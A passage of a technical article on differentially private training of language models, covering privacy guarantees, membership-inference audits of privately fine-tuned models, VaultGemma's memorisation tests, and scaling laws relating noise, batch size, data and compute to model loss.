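- The guarantee of Şimşekli and colleagues for heavy-tailed noise includes non-convex losses, but *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* objects that it depends strongly on the number of parameters and may be vacuous in practice.
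- Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, draw Gaussian noise only once, add it to the training objective and release the result of ordinary gradient descent. Their privacy proof covers regularised linear models such as logistic regression.

A developer of a language model therefore still has to calculate ε as if every step were public.

### Attacks on privately trained models

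Audits measure how much trained models leak by attacking them. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), the attacker inserts gradients designed to leave the largest possible trace in the final model. Reviewing such work, Annamalai notes that attacks on the final model come close to the theoretical limit when every step uses all the data but fall short of it with random batches. Either the attacks are too weak or the guarantees overstate the leakage for ordinary loss functions.

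In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked privately fine-tuned models, mainly Pythia with one billion parameters. Their attack compares the model's predictions with those of a reference model to judge whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

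Without differential privacy, the strongest attack averaged 0.98 on text unlike the pretraining data and 1.00 on text similar to it. At ε = 8, the averages were 0.73 and 0.78. A weaker attack, which used the original pretrained model as its reference, averaged only 0.51 and 0.55. Fine-tuning data that merely resembled the pretraining data leaked about as much as data the model had already seen in pretraining.

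The results at ε = 0.1 are harder to interpret. The strongest attack had average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64, and reached 0.80 for full fine-tuning on GitHub code. With a tiny δ, exchanging a training text for an unused one can change the probability of any ranking by at most a factor of e^0.2, which limits the expected AUC to about 0.55. Leakage from a correctly trained model cannot explain the higher scores. The training texts and the unused texts may have differed in some other way, or the reference model may have helped separate them, since the researchers trained it on another split of the same data. An error in the private training is also possible.

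Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with at most 10% of the text changed. Google detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier non-private Gemma model it tested had some. This is encouraging for verbatim copying, but the test does not cover private facts restated in different words.

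None of these audits compares noise families at the same privacy guarantee. Marek and colleagues vary the data and the fine-tuning method, as does *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), and VaultGemma uses only Gaussian noise. Such a comparison on a large model should find almost no difference if the earlier argument about spread-out gradients is right.

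### The √2 beside data, compute and batch size

At equal privacy, then, the noise family mainly affects how well the model learns. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for judging this effect. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words, always with Gaussian noise. Their main variable was the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. They tried zero and 18 other values, each half the one before. Replacing Gaussian with Laplace noise at the same guarantee would move a run by half a step on this scale.

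The table gives the lowest predicted training loss for several numbers of people and values of ε, at δ = 10⁻⁸. Each entry assumes enough computing power that more would bring little benefit.

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Laplace noise would raise the loss. When the noise multiplier is large, the noise-batch ratio for T steps and N people is √T/(μN), so √2 times the noise is again equivalent to losing 29% of the data, here counted in people. Interpolating between 10 million and 100 million people at ε = 1 gives an increase of about 0.2. Interpolating between ε = 1 and ε = 4 for 10 million people gives nearly the same figure. Having ten times as many people, and the computing power to use their text,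 lowers the loss by 1.5.

The choice of privacy unit can matter more than the noise. Protecting Enron senders instead of single emails reduces the number of units from 240,173 to about 18,000, a factor of 13, while the switch to Laplace noise is equivalent to a factor of 1.4. (Averaging several emails per sender recovers some of the loss.)

Batch size also has a large effect when batches are small. McKenna and colleagues compared three ways to use 10¹⁹ operations to train on the text of 10 million people. One was to train a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, close to what scaling laws for ordinary training recommend. Another was to train a 41-million-parameter model with batches of 15,879. By a rough calculation at ε = 1, the second option's noise-batch ratio is less than a fifth of the first's. At most privacy levels, the larger model performed very poorly.

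Training with a well-chosen combination of model size, batch size and number of steps took 5 to 100 times less compute than such baselines, at similar privacy and accuracy. The best private models are also much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without.

These predictions assume that results for other batch sizes can be calculated from the noise-batch ratio, because McKenna and colleagues ran every main experiment with batches of 1,024. The assumption did not fully hold when they tested it on their smallest model, where smaller batches unexpectedly gave a lower loss at medium and high noise. VaultGemma's developers still predicted its final loss to within 1% using a modified version of the approach.

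Even with these choices, private training greatly reduces accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for the largest GPT-2, from 2019. Part of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that when the models generated text on AI topics, on average 43% of VaultGemma's factual statements were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2.

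Training that used less memory and computation would allow larger batches. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length of each gradient with random probes instead of calculating it exactly. In tests on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with long texts, this matched the accuracy of ordinary DP-SGD with much less memory and computation, and required a similar amount of noise. But beyond some point, more computing power cannot make up for having text from too few people. McKenna and colleagues suggest that, at an ε of about 10, training a billion-parameter model optimally could take text from a billion people and around 10²³ operations.
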